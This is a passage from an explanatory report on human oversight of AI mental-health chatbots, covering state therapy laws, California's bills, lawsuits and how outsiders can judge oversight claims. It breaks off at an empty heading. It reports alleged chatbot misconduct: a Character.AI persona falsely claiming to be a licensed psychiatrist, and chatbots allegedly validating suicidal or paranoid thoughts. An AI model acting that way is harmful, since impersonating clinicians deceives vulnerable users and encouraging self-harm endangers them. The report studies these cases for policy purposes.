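The data protection tests mostly don't cover this case because they regulate decisions that organisations make about people, and Anna makes this decision about herself. Her complete reliance on the chatbot doesn't change that. If a clinic had used the same sentence to cancel her appointment, all the tests could have applied, although Anna would have gone without care either way.

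Device law suits the problem better because it can cover software that gives a patient bad advice. But whether it applies depends on the maker's intended purpose, so a company that sells a therapy chatbot for depression faces far more regulation than one whose general chatbot gives Anna the same answer. Some US states have tried to close this gap with laws aimed at AI therapy and companion chatbots.

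## What do US states require of therapists and chatbot makers?

States license therapists, so they can regulate AI therapy even where federal device law doesn't apply. In the first three months of 2026, legislators in 36 states introduced more than 70 bills on chatbots, according to *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), a review by the law firm Holland & Knight. By mid-2026, 20 states had enacted AI laws affecting healthcare.

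According to the same review, five states banned AI therapy chatbots in 2026, joining Illinois and Nevada, which had adopted restrictions in 2025. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists the same seven. However, some of these laws don't ban the chatbots themselves. Tennessee's, for example, only stops companies from presenting AI as a therapist, so a company could keep its chatbot and change the description.

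### Four kinds of rule for chatbot makers

National Law Review cites the statute behind each state's rule. Sorted by what they demand of a company, the rules look like this:

| Rule | States | Could a company offer Anna a therapy chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| No offering of AI therapy | Nevada | No |
| Therapy must come from a qualified professional | Illinois, Maine, Rhode Island, Vermont | Not if the chatbot itself provides the therapy |
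| No presenting AI as a therapist | Tennessee, Colorado | Yes, under another description |
| Disclosure | Utah | Yes, if the chatbot discloses that it is AI |

Nevada has the strictest rule. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars companies from offering a system "specifically programmed" to provide what would be professional mental health care if a person provided it. Diagnosis counts as care, so Anna's app could be illegal there for telling her that she had "mild depression". A general chatbot that gave her the same answer would probably be legal, because its maker did not program it specifically to provide such care.

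Nevada also forbids companies from knowingly causing their systems to claim to be therapists. A language model can generate this claim without anyone intending it, so a company might argue that it had not acted knowingly. Each violation can cost up to $15,000.

The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* objects that the law could deny residents a safe and effective new treatment. This objection is strongest for closely supervised chatbots like Therabot, which have better evidence behind them but are not exempt from Nevada's ban.

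The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* defines therapy broadly, as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental health, which could easily include Anna's app. But the Act exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, and the app's maker could argue that a mood diary with exercises is self-help. As with wellness products under device law, a lot may depend on the marketing. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending partly on the degree of harm.

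The rules in Tennessee, Colorado and Utah protect people from being misled about what they are talking to, which matters to someone who trusts a chatbot because it claims to have a therapist's training. They would not have helped Anna, who knew she was using software and relied on its answer anyway. One provision of Nevada's law might have helped her. It requires the state to publish recommended practices for people who turn to AI with a mental health problem, and these may include advice on when to see a professional.

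### What therapists may delegate

In Nevada, licensed therapists may use AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling, billing and organising session notes, but not for care itself. Other states let them use it to draft some clinical material.

| State | What AI may do for a therapist | What the therapist must do |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | Administrative tasks only | "Independently review the accuracy" of output used for billing and session notes |
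| Rhode Island | Not determine recommendations or treatment plans, with limited exceptions | Make those decisions |
| Illinois | Draft recommendations and treatment plans, but not detect emotions | Review and approve the drafts |
| Colorado, Maine | Draft recommendations and treatment plans, but not make independent clinical decisions | Review and approve the drafts |

Illinois is unusual in forbidding therapists to let AI "detect emotions or mental states", even if they check the result. The rule would probably stop Anna's therapist from using software that analyses her voice for signs of depression. The rule makes some sense, because a therapist who leaves such observations to software has less independent information for judging the software's other output. But the Act doesn't define a mental state. If suicidal thoughts count as one, the rule could also stop a therapist from using software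 to look for warning signs in a client's messages, where an extra check might save a life.

Illinois therapists also may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients, even if they supervise it closely. A therapist who gave Anna a chatbot to use between sessions could therefore break the law, even if the therapist read the conversations. Anna could still use a general chatbot without telling her therapist, which would mean less human control. These limits may not apply to psychiatrists, because the Act excludes physicians from its definition of a licensed professional.

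### Whether a signature is enough

The Illinois Act requires "review and approval" but defines neither term. If Anna's therapist approved an AI treatment plan after barely glancing at it, she could claim to have complied. The Act makes her fully responsible for the output, which gives her a reason to be careful, but a careless approval may go unnoticed unless it leads to a complaint. National Law Review describes the Colorado and Maine rules in similar terms, so they may have the same weakness.

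Nevada's wording is better because it requires therapists to review the accuracy of session notes independently. To do that, a therapist has to compare a note with something else, such as her own memory of the session, rather than just read it. But this duty covers only billing and notes, because Nevada doesn't let AI do the clinical work where careful review would matter most.

Neither statute sets a minimum review time, lists the information a reviewer must see or requires anyone to measure how many errors the review catches. California's privacy regulations are stricter than both because they require a reviewer to look at other relevant information. The rules in Tennessee and Utah on how companies present chatbots do not require anyone to review a conversation.

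### California's SB 903

California nearly adopted its own review rule for therapy. According to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), the Assembly passed the bill 74 to 1, and the Senate gave it final approval 40 to 0 at the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026.

SB 903 would have stopped companies from advertising therapy through companion chatbots. Therapists could have used AI for administrative and supplementary support, which included preparing notes and tracking clients' progress. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) sets out what the July version would have forbidden AI to do without a licensed professional's review and approval:

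- make therapeutic decisions
- communicate with clients as part of therapy
- generate recommendations, assessment results, diagnoses or treatment plans
- detect emotions or mental states
- perform triage or screening

An earlier version of the bill had banned most of these outright. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026) describes the amendment that extended the review-and-approval exception to the whole list, which made the bill more flexible than the Illinois Act. The amendment also made one item hard to interpret, because a therapist can approve a treatment plan before anyone follows it but could hardly approve each of a chatbot's replies before the user sees it. The bill had a separate exception for chatbots that the FDA had approved or cleared for therapeutic communication, but no generative AI product had that status.

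**The case for the bill.** *As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice* (Ibarra, 2026) reports that Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, wanted to let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy. The sponsors were three associations representing therapists, psychologists and behavioural health providers, and a healthcare workers' union. They argued that AI lacks clinical judgement and accountability and cannot reliably recognise a crisis or the subtle cues that clinicians learn to detect. In a press release from Padilla's office, *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, Ben Eichert of the union said that the bill established "meaningful human oversight".

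That claim was too strong. The official analyses list the bill's definitions of consent, triage and several other terms, but none of review. Clinicians who review AI advice still accept many of its mistakes, so requiring their approval would not guarantee much.

The Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses many of the state's therapists, found a related problem in a draft that made AI analysis of clients' progress "subject to review". The phrase could be read as allowing a professional to review the analysis without requiring it. Legislators changed it to "reviewed" at the board's suggestion. They did not add the same requirement for AI-written therapy notes, although an error in a note can influence treatment for months. The board had already received complaints about therapists' use of AI, including one about a therapist who used it during a session to guide what they said to a client.

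The California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association argued against the bill, saying that existing licensing law already prohibits therapy by AI and that the bill would instead restrict screening and scheduling tools that help patients reach the right care. The complaint about scheduling was weak, because the bill expressly allowed it as administrative support. The complaint about screening had merit, because a licensed professional would have had to approve every rating an intake chatbot made of a person's need for therapy. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) took a neutral position on the July version of the bill.

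Newsom largely agreed with the opponents. He wrote in his veto message that the bill would limit clinicians' use of tools, including by "requiring routine screening determinations to receive direct approval". He also thought its definitions were broad enough to harm legitimate clinical software that was never meant to replace therapy.

He was right that checking every routine result could use up a lot of clinicians' time for little benefit. But a rating as ordinary as Anna's "mild depression" can be wrong. A narrower bill could require approval only when the software turns someone away or assigns them a long wait, since those people may not meet a clinician who could correct an error.

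Newsom invited the legislature to try again with a narrower bill. Padilla has said he will reintroduce the legislation in the 2027–28 session, which convenes on 7 December 2026.

### What AB 1979 requires instead

On the same day as the veto, Newsom signed AB 1979, which covers healthcare in general. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) explains that health facilities, clinics and physicians must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider exercises independent clinical judgement whenever AI output informs a patient's care. AI may not independently perform clinical functions reserved for licensed professionals, or direct unlicensed staff in performing them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

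SB 903 would have required approval of particular outputs, whereas AB 1979 concerns how the clinician reaches a decision. AB 1979's approach avoids the thousand signatures and gives regulators a better argument against nominal review, because a doctor who signs off on "mild depression" without opening Anna's record has hardly exercised independent judgement. Its weak point is the phrase "reasonable steps", since a clinic might claim to have taken them by writing a policy and holding a training session, even if its doctors still had six minutes per patient.

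The dispute over screening could also arise again under AB 1979. If triage counts as a clinical function reserved for licensed professionals, an intake chatbot is not allowed to perform it independently, and clinics will need to decide how much human involvement makes using the chatbot for triage lawful.

Clinicians also need to be free to disagree with the software. AB 2575, which Newsom vetoed too, would have protected healthcare workers from retaliation for relying on AI advice or declining to rely on it. It would also have stopped developers and others responsible for an AI system from escaping liability by blaming a clinician who failed to override it. Newsom thought one of the bill's standards of proof was impractical and that the state's labour commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge such cases. Those are reasonable objections to the bill's design, but without protection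 from retaliation, a therapist whose employer expects her to accept most recommendations may be afraid to reject them even when she has the authority to do so.

AB 1979 gives Anna little protection when she uses an app at home. A business that offers consumers a "health care chatbot" must protect her information under the state's medical confidentiality law, but the rest of the rules for healthcare providers don't apply to it. Other California laws add some protection. AB 489 bars AI from implying it is a licensed professional. SB 243 requires companion chatbot companies to have procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people harmed by a violation sue. SB 1119, signed in September, adds independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

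### Limits on insurers

Anna's therapist could review everything carefully and still lose her as a client if an insurer used software that denied her coverage. National Law Review lists seven states that prohibit health plans from using AI to make clinical decisions without a clinician's involvement: Alabama, California, Colorado, Georgia, Indiana, Iowa and Nebraska. The Colorado and Georgia laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Similar bills in Congress would cover group health plans and Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare.

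These laws should stop an insurer from automatically refusing Anna's sessions whenever her severity score falls below a threshold. They may do less about systems such as UnitedHealth's ALERT, where software picked out the cases but a psychologist, however rushed, made the final decision. An insurer could argue that picking out cases is not a clinical decision. To prevent review in name only, a law would have to specify what the clinician must examine, including information from the patient's therapist.

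Starting in January 2027, Colorado will bar its health plans from paying for AI psychotherapy. The ban removes one incentive to replace therapists with cheaper software, but people who can afford a chatbot subscription can still buy one. Medicare's ACCESS pilot, by contrast, is open to companies that offer mental health chatbots.

### The Pennsylvania complaint

In the leading enforcement case, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine filed a complaint on 1 May 2026 against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, where users talk to AI characters. The complaint does not depend on any of the new therapy laws. The law firm Holland & Knight calls it the first action by a state medical board to allege that a chatbot practised medicine without authorisation.

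The complaint concerns a character called Emilie. According to the board, Emilie claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist trained at Imperial College London, gave a made-up Pennsylvania licence number and offered to do psychiatric assessments.

The company replies that its characters are fictional and intended for entertainment and role-play, and points to disclaimers on the platform. This defence has some force, since nobody would prosecute an actor for playing a doctor, but actors don't usually offer to assess people in the audience. In many states, using a protected title or claiming to be authorised to practise can itself break the law, so a general disclaimer may not help much if the character then contradicts it. Holland & Knight's account of 9 November reported no ruling, and the allegations remain unproven.

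A win for the board would support the California hospitals' argument that existing licensing law can deal with AI therapists. It would be less useful against a chatbot that never claimed to be a doctor and told Anna she didn't need one. The board would then have to argue that the advice itself was the practice of medicine, which could be harder to prove than a false licence number.

Other cases against Character Technologies are based on different laws. Kentucky sued the company in January, alleging that its chatbot encouraged suicide and self-injury and exposed minors to sexual content. The same month, families in four states settled five lawsuits over chatbots' alleged role in young people's deaths or severe mental health crises. The families alleged that the chatbots had no clinical escalation procedures and did not notify parents when minors said they intended to harm themselves. Settlements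 can compensate families and pressure companies, but they don't establish what the law requires.

Licensing boards may also struggle to decide which of them should act. SB 903 would have referred violations to the "appropriate" board, but the Board of Behavioral Sciences pointed out that a chatbot may offer therapy without claiming any particular profession. Four California boards could then each have claimed the case or left it to another. The Board of Behavioral Sciences expected about 150 extra complaints a year about its own licensees and asked for a half-time analyst to handle them. It could not estimate how much work companies' chatbots would create.

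### Federal pressure on state laws

The Trump administration wants fewer state rules. Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, promotes a "minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI" and opposes "cumbersome regulation". In late September 2026, while Newsom was considering California's bills, heads of leading AI companies met President Trump in Washington. They endorsed a federal approach that favours industry self-regulation, but Newsom still signed AB 1979.

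An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress could override state laws. The effect on mental health care would depend on the wording of the override. A federal law that overrode only state rules written specifically for AI could remove Nevada's ban and Illinois's review requirement, and still let Pennsylvania pursue Emilie under the licensing rules that apply to people.

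## Must a human always be involved?

The dispute over SB 903 was about which AI outputs a licensed professional should have to approve. Some experts doubt that a person will need to approve every output once the software is good enough. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Must there always be a human in the loop?*, five specialists give different answers. Arthur Kleinman, a psychiatrist and anthropologist, says always. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the Therabot project, says yes for now, with the level of oversight depending on the evidence of safety. Hank Greely, a law professor, says it depends, but wants those promoting AI to prove that it does at least as well without a person. Daniel Barron would decide task by task. Robert Levenson, a psychologist, wants to know how often terrible events happen with chatbots compared with human therapists.

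Greely and Kleinman are closer on whether people should supervise the system as a whole. Greely would let AI treat some patients alone if the evidence supported it, but he still wants people to decide whether and how anyone uses it. Kleinman argues mainly that outside experts must assess AI's results because nobody has shown that it can evaluate its own workings without bias. That is a good argument for independent studies and audits, but it doesn't show that a nurse has to read Anna's conversation.

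The American Psychological Association and the American Psychiatric Association have both called for more clinical oversight of chatbots and for a human in the loop, Alison Darcy, who founded the company behind Woebot, tells the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Both associations have an interest in the answer because autonomous software could take work from their members, and people who build chatbots have an interest too. A bigger difficulty is that "a human in the loop" could mean a nurse who interviews Anna or one who has twenty seconds to approve a finding of "mild depression".

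### Catching errors

Clinicians who review AI output miss many of its mistakes and sometimes replace correct answers with wrong ones. Greely accepts that care might sometimes work better without "potentially interfering humans".

Suppose software gets 5% of yes-or-no assessments wrong, a clinician gets 10% wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases they would disagree 140 times, and the software would be right in 95 of those. If the clinician always overrode the software when they disagreed, she would correct 45 errors and introduce 95, doubling the total from 50 to 100.

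So if software becomes more accurate than the average clinician, giving the clinician the last word could make care worse. But 45 of the software's 50 errors are among the 140 cases where it and the clinician disagree. If someone phoned those 140 patients and checked their records, the service could fix many of the errors. Catching errors is therefore still a reason to gather more information about disagreements, although the clinician would have to assess all 1,000 cases first to find them. The clinician also needs independent information, because two assessments based only on what Anna typed would both miss the birth.

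Software might also outperform most clinicians on average and still do badly with a particular group, such as new mothers. Widely used software can repeat the same mistake across a whole country, whereas one doctor's mistakes affect only that doctor's patients. Reviewers reading one case at a time could easily miss the pattern, so somebody has to compare results between groups of patients.

Therapists rarely have their work checked once their training ends, so Levenson also suggests that AI could review recordings of their sessions for signs of suicide risk. He asks whether any client would want a therapist who worked without such a system if it proved reliable.

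### Acting in an emergency

Greater accuracy barely weakens the argument from emergencies. Software may detect that Anna is in danger, but it can't go to her home, stay with her or examine her. It could dial a number by itself, but a person would still have to answer and know what to do.

This argument supports providing a fast way to reach a person, not requiring a person to approve every message. Barron considers it non-negotiable that both AI and medical students have clear protocols for when to seek help.

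### The relationship itself

Some people think a human therapist is part of the treatment, however good the software's advice becomes. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *What are the potential unintended consequences of AI-driven mental health care*, the sociologist Sherry Turkle argues that patients are cured by their relationship with the therapist. She calls a conversation with a chatbot "one-on-none" and says a chatbot can only perform empathy, since it has never been a child or feared death.

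Darcy replies that the relationship is a means to an end and one of several things that make therapy work. People who feel understood and respected are more willing to do demanding exercises. Researchers can measure the relationship with the Working Alliance Inventory, a questionnaire about the tasks, the goals and the bond between client and therapist. Darcy is much warier of companion apps, where the relationship is the product and the company may profit from dependence.

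The Therabot trial counts against a strong version of Turkle's claim, because users improved more than people on the waiting list even though no human therapist took part in the users' conversations. But Turkle wants therapy to develop a capacity for relationships, empathy and resilience, which a depression questionnaire doesn't measure. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences also noted that no study had examined whether improvements last after people stop using such tools.

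Her argument holds however accurate AI becomes, but it applies to therapy, not to renewing a prescription. It is also a better reason to offer Anna a therapist than to forbid her a chatbot she prefers.

### Answering for harm

A clinician who could lose her licence has a reason to be careful, and a patient who is harmed needs somebody to hold responsible. Even accurate software would harm some people, so this need would remain. But a company that accepts responsibility and can pay compensation could meet it without having a person review each case.

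Making the reviewer responsible can also put the blame in the wrong place. Madeleine Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and its maker. In one of her cases, the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors. Much of the blame went to the pilots, who suddenly had to fly a plane that normally flew itself.

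The nurse with twenty seconds is in a similar position. If Anna comes to harm, the nurse's employer can point to her signature, even though the employer set her workload. Reviewers who face no consequences may stop paying attention, so it is fair to hold a reviewer responsible when she has the time and information to reject an output. When she doesn't, whoever limited her time or information should answer for the result.

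### What the lawsuits have decided

With a consumer chatbot, the person closest to the conversation is usually the user. This is central to the case over Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. In their *Complaint* (2025), his parents make seven claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. They allege that ChatGPT went from helping with his homework to acting as a "suicide coach". Courthouse News quotes their claim that it was "functioning exactly as designed" when it validated his most self-destructive thoughts. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their further claim that OpenAI uses technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm.

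OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company blames his misuse and says he broke its terms, which prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. OpenAI also says that the complaint quotes his chats selectively, that he had suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT, and that he told the chatbot people had ignored his cries for help. The family's lawyer replies that Adam used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

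OpenAI also cites a term that forbids users to rely on its output as "a sole source of truth or factual information". This makes the user responsible for checking the output, and both sides say this user was a suicidal teenager. A court might accept the term as a defence, but it is hard to see how it could have protected the teenager.

No court is known to have ruled on whether OpenAI is liable. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), issued on 3 February, coordinated the Raine case with 11 others and paused them all until a coordination trial judge could take over. OpenAI had supported this and Adam's father had opposed it. The order covers only how the courts will manage the cases.

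The first cases against Character.AI ended without a verdict. Megan Garcia alleged that the company lacked safeguards to stop her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, from forming an inappropriate relationship with a chatbot, and that it did not respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm. In May 2025 a federal judge did not accept the argument that the First Amendment protects chatbots as a reason to dismiss the case, according to ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* (2025). Garcia could also treat the app as a product, which mattered because product liability law does not cover services, according to Futurism. The judge let her try to prove her claims but did not decide whether they were true.

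She never had to prove her claims, because her lawsuit was one of the five settled in January 2026. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that Character.AI's founders and Google joined the settlement. Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* describes a "mediated settlement in principle" that still needed court approval. The parties did not disclose the terms, and the agreement does not establish that the chatbots caused any of the harm.

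In October 2026, Character.AI announced that it had entered bankruptcy and was looking for a buyer (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Bankruptcy generally pauses private lawsuits and leaves claimants competing with other creditors. A legal right to compensation may therefore be worth little unless the company has insurance or a wealthier co-defendant, such as Google in Garcia's lawsuit.

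### Would a human reviewer have helped?

The clearest allegation about the lack of a human reviewer comes from the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their claim that on 30 March 2026 he asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that nobody alerted them before he died 23 days later. If so, even a weekly review could have given someone a chance to contact the family, though the reviewer might not have recognised the danger and a call might not have saved him.

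Timing could matter as much in the other cases. According to court documents cited by Duffy, Sewell was messaging the chatbot in the moments before his death. A review the next day would have been too late for those messages, though perhaps not for his earlier ones about self-harm.

Relying on the user to check the output also does little to protect other people. One suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, and alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let the suit continue alongside a related state case. That ruling also did not decide liability.

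California courts have recognised since the 1970s that therapists may have a duty to protect people their patients threaten. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* that OpenAI told a federal court in November that it should not have to meet psychotherapists' standard for warning the authorities about credible threats. Therapists know far more about their patients than OpenAI knows about most users. But if courts base the duty on what a company's staff have read, companies could have a reason to stop staff from reading users' conversations.

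*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints filed on 13 and 14 October, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, so they may not need to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death or that a reviewer would have prevented it.

### When the alternative is no care

Requiring human involvement also limits how many people a service can help, which matters most to those who would otherwise get no care. Jacobson describes lower cost and larger scale as the main benefits of operating without human oversight, but still considers the risks unacceptably high.

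Whether a human must always be involved depends on numbers like those in this invented example. Suppose 10,000 people want help and a service has enough clinicians to supervise AI care for 1,000 of them. Serious harm affects 0.1% of users with supervision and 0.5% without it.

| Serious harm among people who get no care | Total harmed if 1,000 get supervised care and 9,000 get none | Total harmed if all 10,000 get unsupervised care |
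|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 28 | 50 |
| 0.54% | 50 | 50 |
| 1% | 91 | 50 |

Requiring supervision reduces harm only if fewer than about 0.54% of the people left without care come to serious harm. Nobody knows the real rates. If the service can identify the 1,000 people at highest risk, it could also supervise only them and let the others use the AI alone.

Turkle objects to treating the shortage of therapists as a given. She argues that the money going into AI could pay to train "an army of mental health professionals" and rebuild places where people meet. That is a serious point for a government planning the next ten years, but it doesn't help Anna while she waits. Much of the money belongs to private companies that might not spend it on therapists.

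### When nobody else is reading

Some people disclose more when they believe no person is involved. Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014), in *It's only a computer*, had people talk to an on-screen interviewer, telling some that it was automated and others that a person was operating it. Those who thought it was automated said they were less afraid to disclose things about themselves, and they showed sadness more openly.

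If a person must read every conversation, users could withhold facts the software needs, especially if they fear that admitting to suicidal thoughts will bring the police. Turkle accepts that people may feel less vulnerable with a program, but thinks this avoids the vulnerability that intimacy requires. For a first disclosure, losing that intimacy seems acceptable if the disclosure leads to help. A service could limit reading to flagged conversations and tell users who might see them. It would then miss some people in danger, but reading everything might drive them to a chatbot that nobody monitors.

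### When review gives false assurance

Requiring human oversight can make a system look safe even when the oversight doesn't work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that people often can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the promise of oversight legitimises flawed or controversial systems that a government might otherwise have rejected. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public gets a say on its adoption.

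Utah's defence of the Doctronic pilot shows how this can happen. Utah pointed to the physicians who reviewed every renewal. That made the pilot easier to defend, but it did not settle whether the pilot would be safe once physicians stopped reviewing renewals.

Green's argument works best for organisations that can decline to adopt a system, such as public clinics and insurers. It is harder to apply to chatbots that millions of people already use, because no agency chose them. Weak oversight can also be better than none, since Therabot's staff corrected some inappropriate replies after they had been sent. Green still seems right to demand evidence, so a service that advertises human review should be able to show how many deliberately planted errors its reviewers catch.

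### How much review each decision needs

Barron defines the clinical task, describes what the AI does and compares it with how people do the same job. He would let AI book appointments and give standard advice on sleep, but expects significant oversight of definitive diagnoses. Judging each task separately fits the evidence better than a single rule for all of mental health care, because the same error rate can do much more harm in one task than in another.

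Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in every 1,000 decisions and a reviewer catches 60% of them. If the AI is choosing relaxation exercises, perhaps 90% of the errors would be noticed anyway at the next appointment, so review would prevent about one of the remaining two. If it is deciding who gets an appointment, perhaps only 10% would be noticed without review, because the people turned away don't come back. Review would then prevent about 11 of the remaining 18, most of them more serious than a badly chosen exercise.

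| Decision | Harm if the AI is wrong | Chance of later correction | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a visit | A short delay | High, because the patient notices | None for each case |
| Suggesting a coping exercise for mild stress | Usually small and easy to reverse | Fairly high, because the patient can stop | Samples after the fact |
| Telling someone to see a doctor | Usually an unnecessary visit | High, because the doctor checks | None for each case |
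| A clinic telling someone they don't need a doctor | Late or missed care | Low | Before effect, with an interview |
| Renewing an antidepressant for a stable patient | Usually small, occasionally severe | Moderate, through the patient or pharmacist | Before effect at first, then less as evidence builds |
| Starting or stopping a psychiatric drug | Possibly severe and hard to reverse | Low if nobody follows up | Before effect, by a prescriber |
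| Refusing to pay for therapy | Lost treatment | Depends on whether the patient can face an appeal | Before effect, with the therapist's account |
| Replying to someone who is suicidal | Possibly fatal | Very low | Immediate reply, with rapid escalation to a person |

Stopping a drug is one of the decisions that a human needs to approve first. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a claim that ChatGPT designed a schedule for a woman with epilepsy to come off the medicine that was keeping her alive. The claim is unproven and concerns epilepsy rather than a mental illness, but stopping a psychiatric drug can also cause harm before anyone can correct the mistake.

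Severity alone doesn't always mean that a human must review the software's decision before it takes effect. A suicidal person who writes at three in the morning could come to harm while waiting for a clinician to approve the reply. It is safer for the software to answer at once, give the number of a crisis line and bring in a human while the conversation continues.

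## How can you tell whether a consumer product is under human control?

A company can advertise human oversight whether its clinicians read every conversation or only helped to design the chatbot. Anna can't see which she is getting, and neither can a doctor or employer who recommends the app to her. They have to work it out from what the company publishes, how it answers their questions and what independent testers have found.

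### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person overseeing AI can reliably reduce its risks only by meeting four conditions. An outsider can ask about each condition separately.

The person needs causal power, which means being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A psychologist who can read Anna's conversation but can't correct the assessment or contact her lacks this power. Sterz and colleagues also warn about "pseudo-options", which seem to give a person influence but don't. A button that sends the psychologist's concerns to an inbox nobody reads would be one example.

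The person also needs access to the relevant facts, including what could reduce the risk. A nurse who sees only "mild depression" lacks these facts, and one who realises that Anna is in danger but has no phone number for her has only some of them. The person doesn't need perfect knowledge. A nurse can recognise that a new mother with a month of low mood needs a proper assessment without understanding how a language model works.

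Self-control means that the person can decide what to do and then do it, which includes staying attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing driverless vehicles, which could be so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander. A clinician reading her hundredth false alarm at four in the morning may have the same problem. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the self-control condition to job design and recommends giving overseers stimulating tasks and some autonomy.

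Finally, the person needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to the interests of users and others. A clinician whose bonus depends on how many alerts she closes has a reason to decide quickly that people are fine.

On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for how well the risk is managed. The nurse with twenty seconds would therefore bear little responsibility for missing the birth. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people felt this difference. After a drone crashed, participants who had overseen it without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had a choice. This finding is about feelings rather than performance, but someone who feels like a bystander may not try very hard to find mistakes.

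Sterz and colleagues treat the effectiveness of oversight as a matter of degree. They deliberately don't specify how much power or knowledge is enough, because this depends on the situation. An outsider therefore has to judge whether the oversight is good enough for a particular decision.

### A procedure for outsiders

1. **Name one decision that the product influences.** "Wellbeing" is too vague, but "whether Anna sees a doctor this week" is specific enough. If a product influences several decisions, go through the procedure for each.
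2. **List the independent information that the decider has.** If an insurance employee knows nothing about Anna except her score, the list is empty and the score is the sole input. If Anna decides, the list might include how she feels, what her sister has noticed and what a doctor once told her.
3. **Ask who sees the output and what they can do about it.** The table below breaks this into smaller questions.
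4. **Ask what proves each answer.** If nothing does, write "unverified". A company that doesn't mention night staff may still have them.

| Question | Condition it tests | A useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the output, and what training do they have? | Access to the facts | Licensed clinicians who have practised on examples of this chatbot's mistakes |
| Do they see it before or after it takes effect? | Causal power | Before the user sees it, or within a stated number of minutes |
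| In what share of cases? | Causal power | A percentage, including a random sample of conversations that software did not flag |
| At what hours? | Causal power and self-control | Staffed hours, length of shifts and what happens at other times |
| What else do they know about the user? | Access to the facts | The medical record, or a conversation with the user |
| Can they change the result? | Causal power | They can correct a reply, stop the chat or phone the user |
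| What does their employer reward? | Fitting intentions | No targets for closing alerts or agreeing with the AI |

These questions overlap with the legal tests of human involvement, especially California's, but anyone can ask them about products those laws don't cover. Companies can answer them. For example, Utah's published terms for Legion include answers to several.

Employees of the company and people buying the product for a workforce can also ask what happens when a reviewer disagrees with the software. Sterz and colleagues point out that having to justify decisions can make reviewers more attentive. But reviewers who must file a report every time they override the AI, and who doubt they could explain themselves well, may accept a wrong output.

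Anna can answer part of the timing question herself. If the chatbot replies within seconds at three in the morning, nobody is approving each reply before she sees it. Any human control must then come from people who set limits in advance, respond to alerts or read conversations later.

The last step needs some judgement, because some company statements are better evidence than others. Calling a product "safe" or "trusted" proves almost nothing. A specific statement in a consent form or help article is better evidence, since a user can point to it if the company does something else. Figures for response times are better still if the company explains how it measured them.

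The best evidence comes from independent tests of whether a person responds. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, describes one such test in *AI Mental Health Apps*. Its researchers simulated psychiatric crises on two school-based apps, Alongside and Sonar, and a person was on the phone to the test account's guardian within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. For that call to happen, the app had to detect the danger, and someone had to be on duty with the guardian's phone number and the authority to call it. The test therefore checked much more than a chatbot's wording, though it can't show how consistently the apps perform.

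Individuals should not try this themselves. A simulated crisis could bring the police to their door and take a clinician away from someone in real danger. They can send the company the questions in the table instead.

### Talkspace's descriptions of Tee

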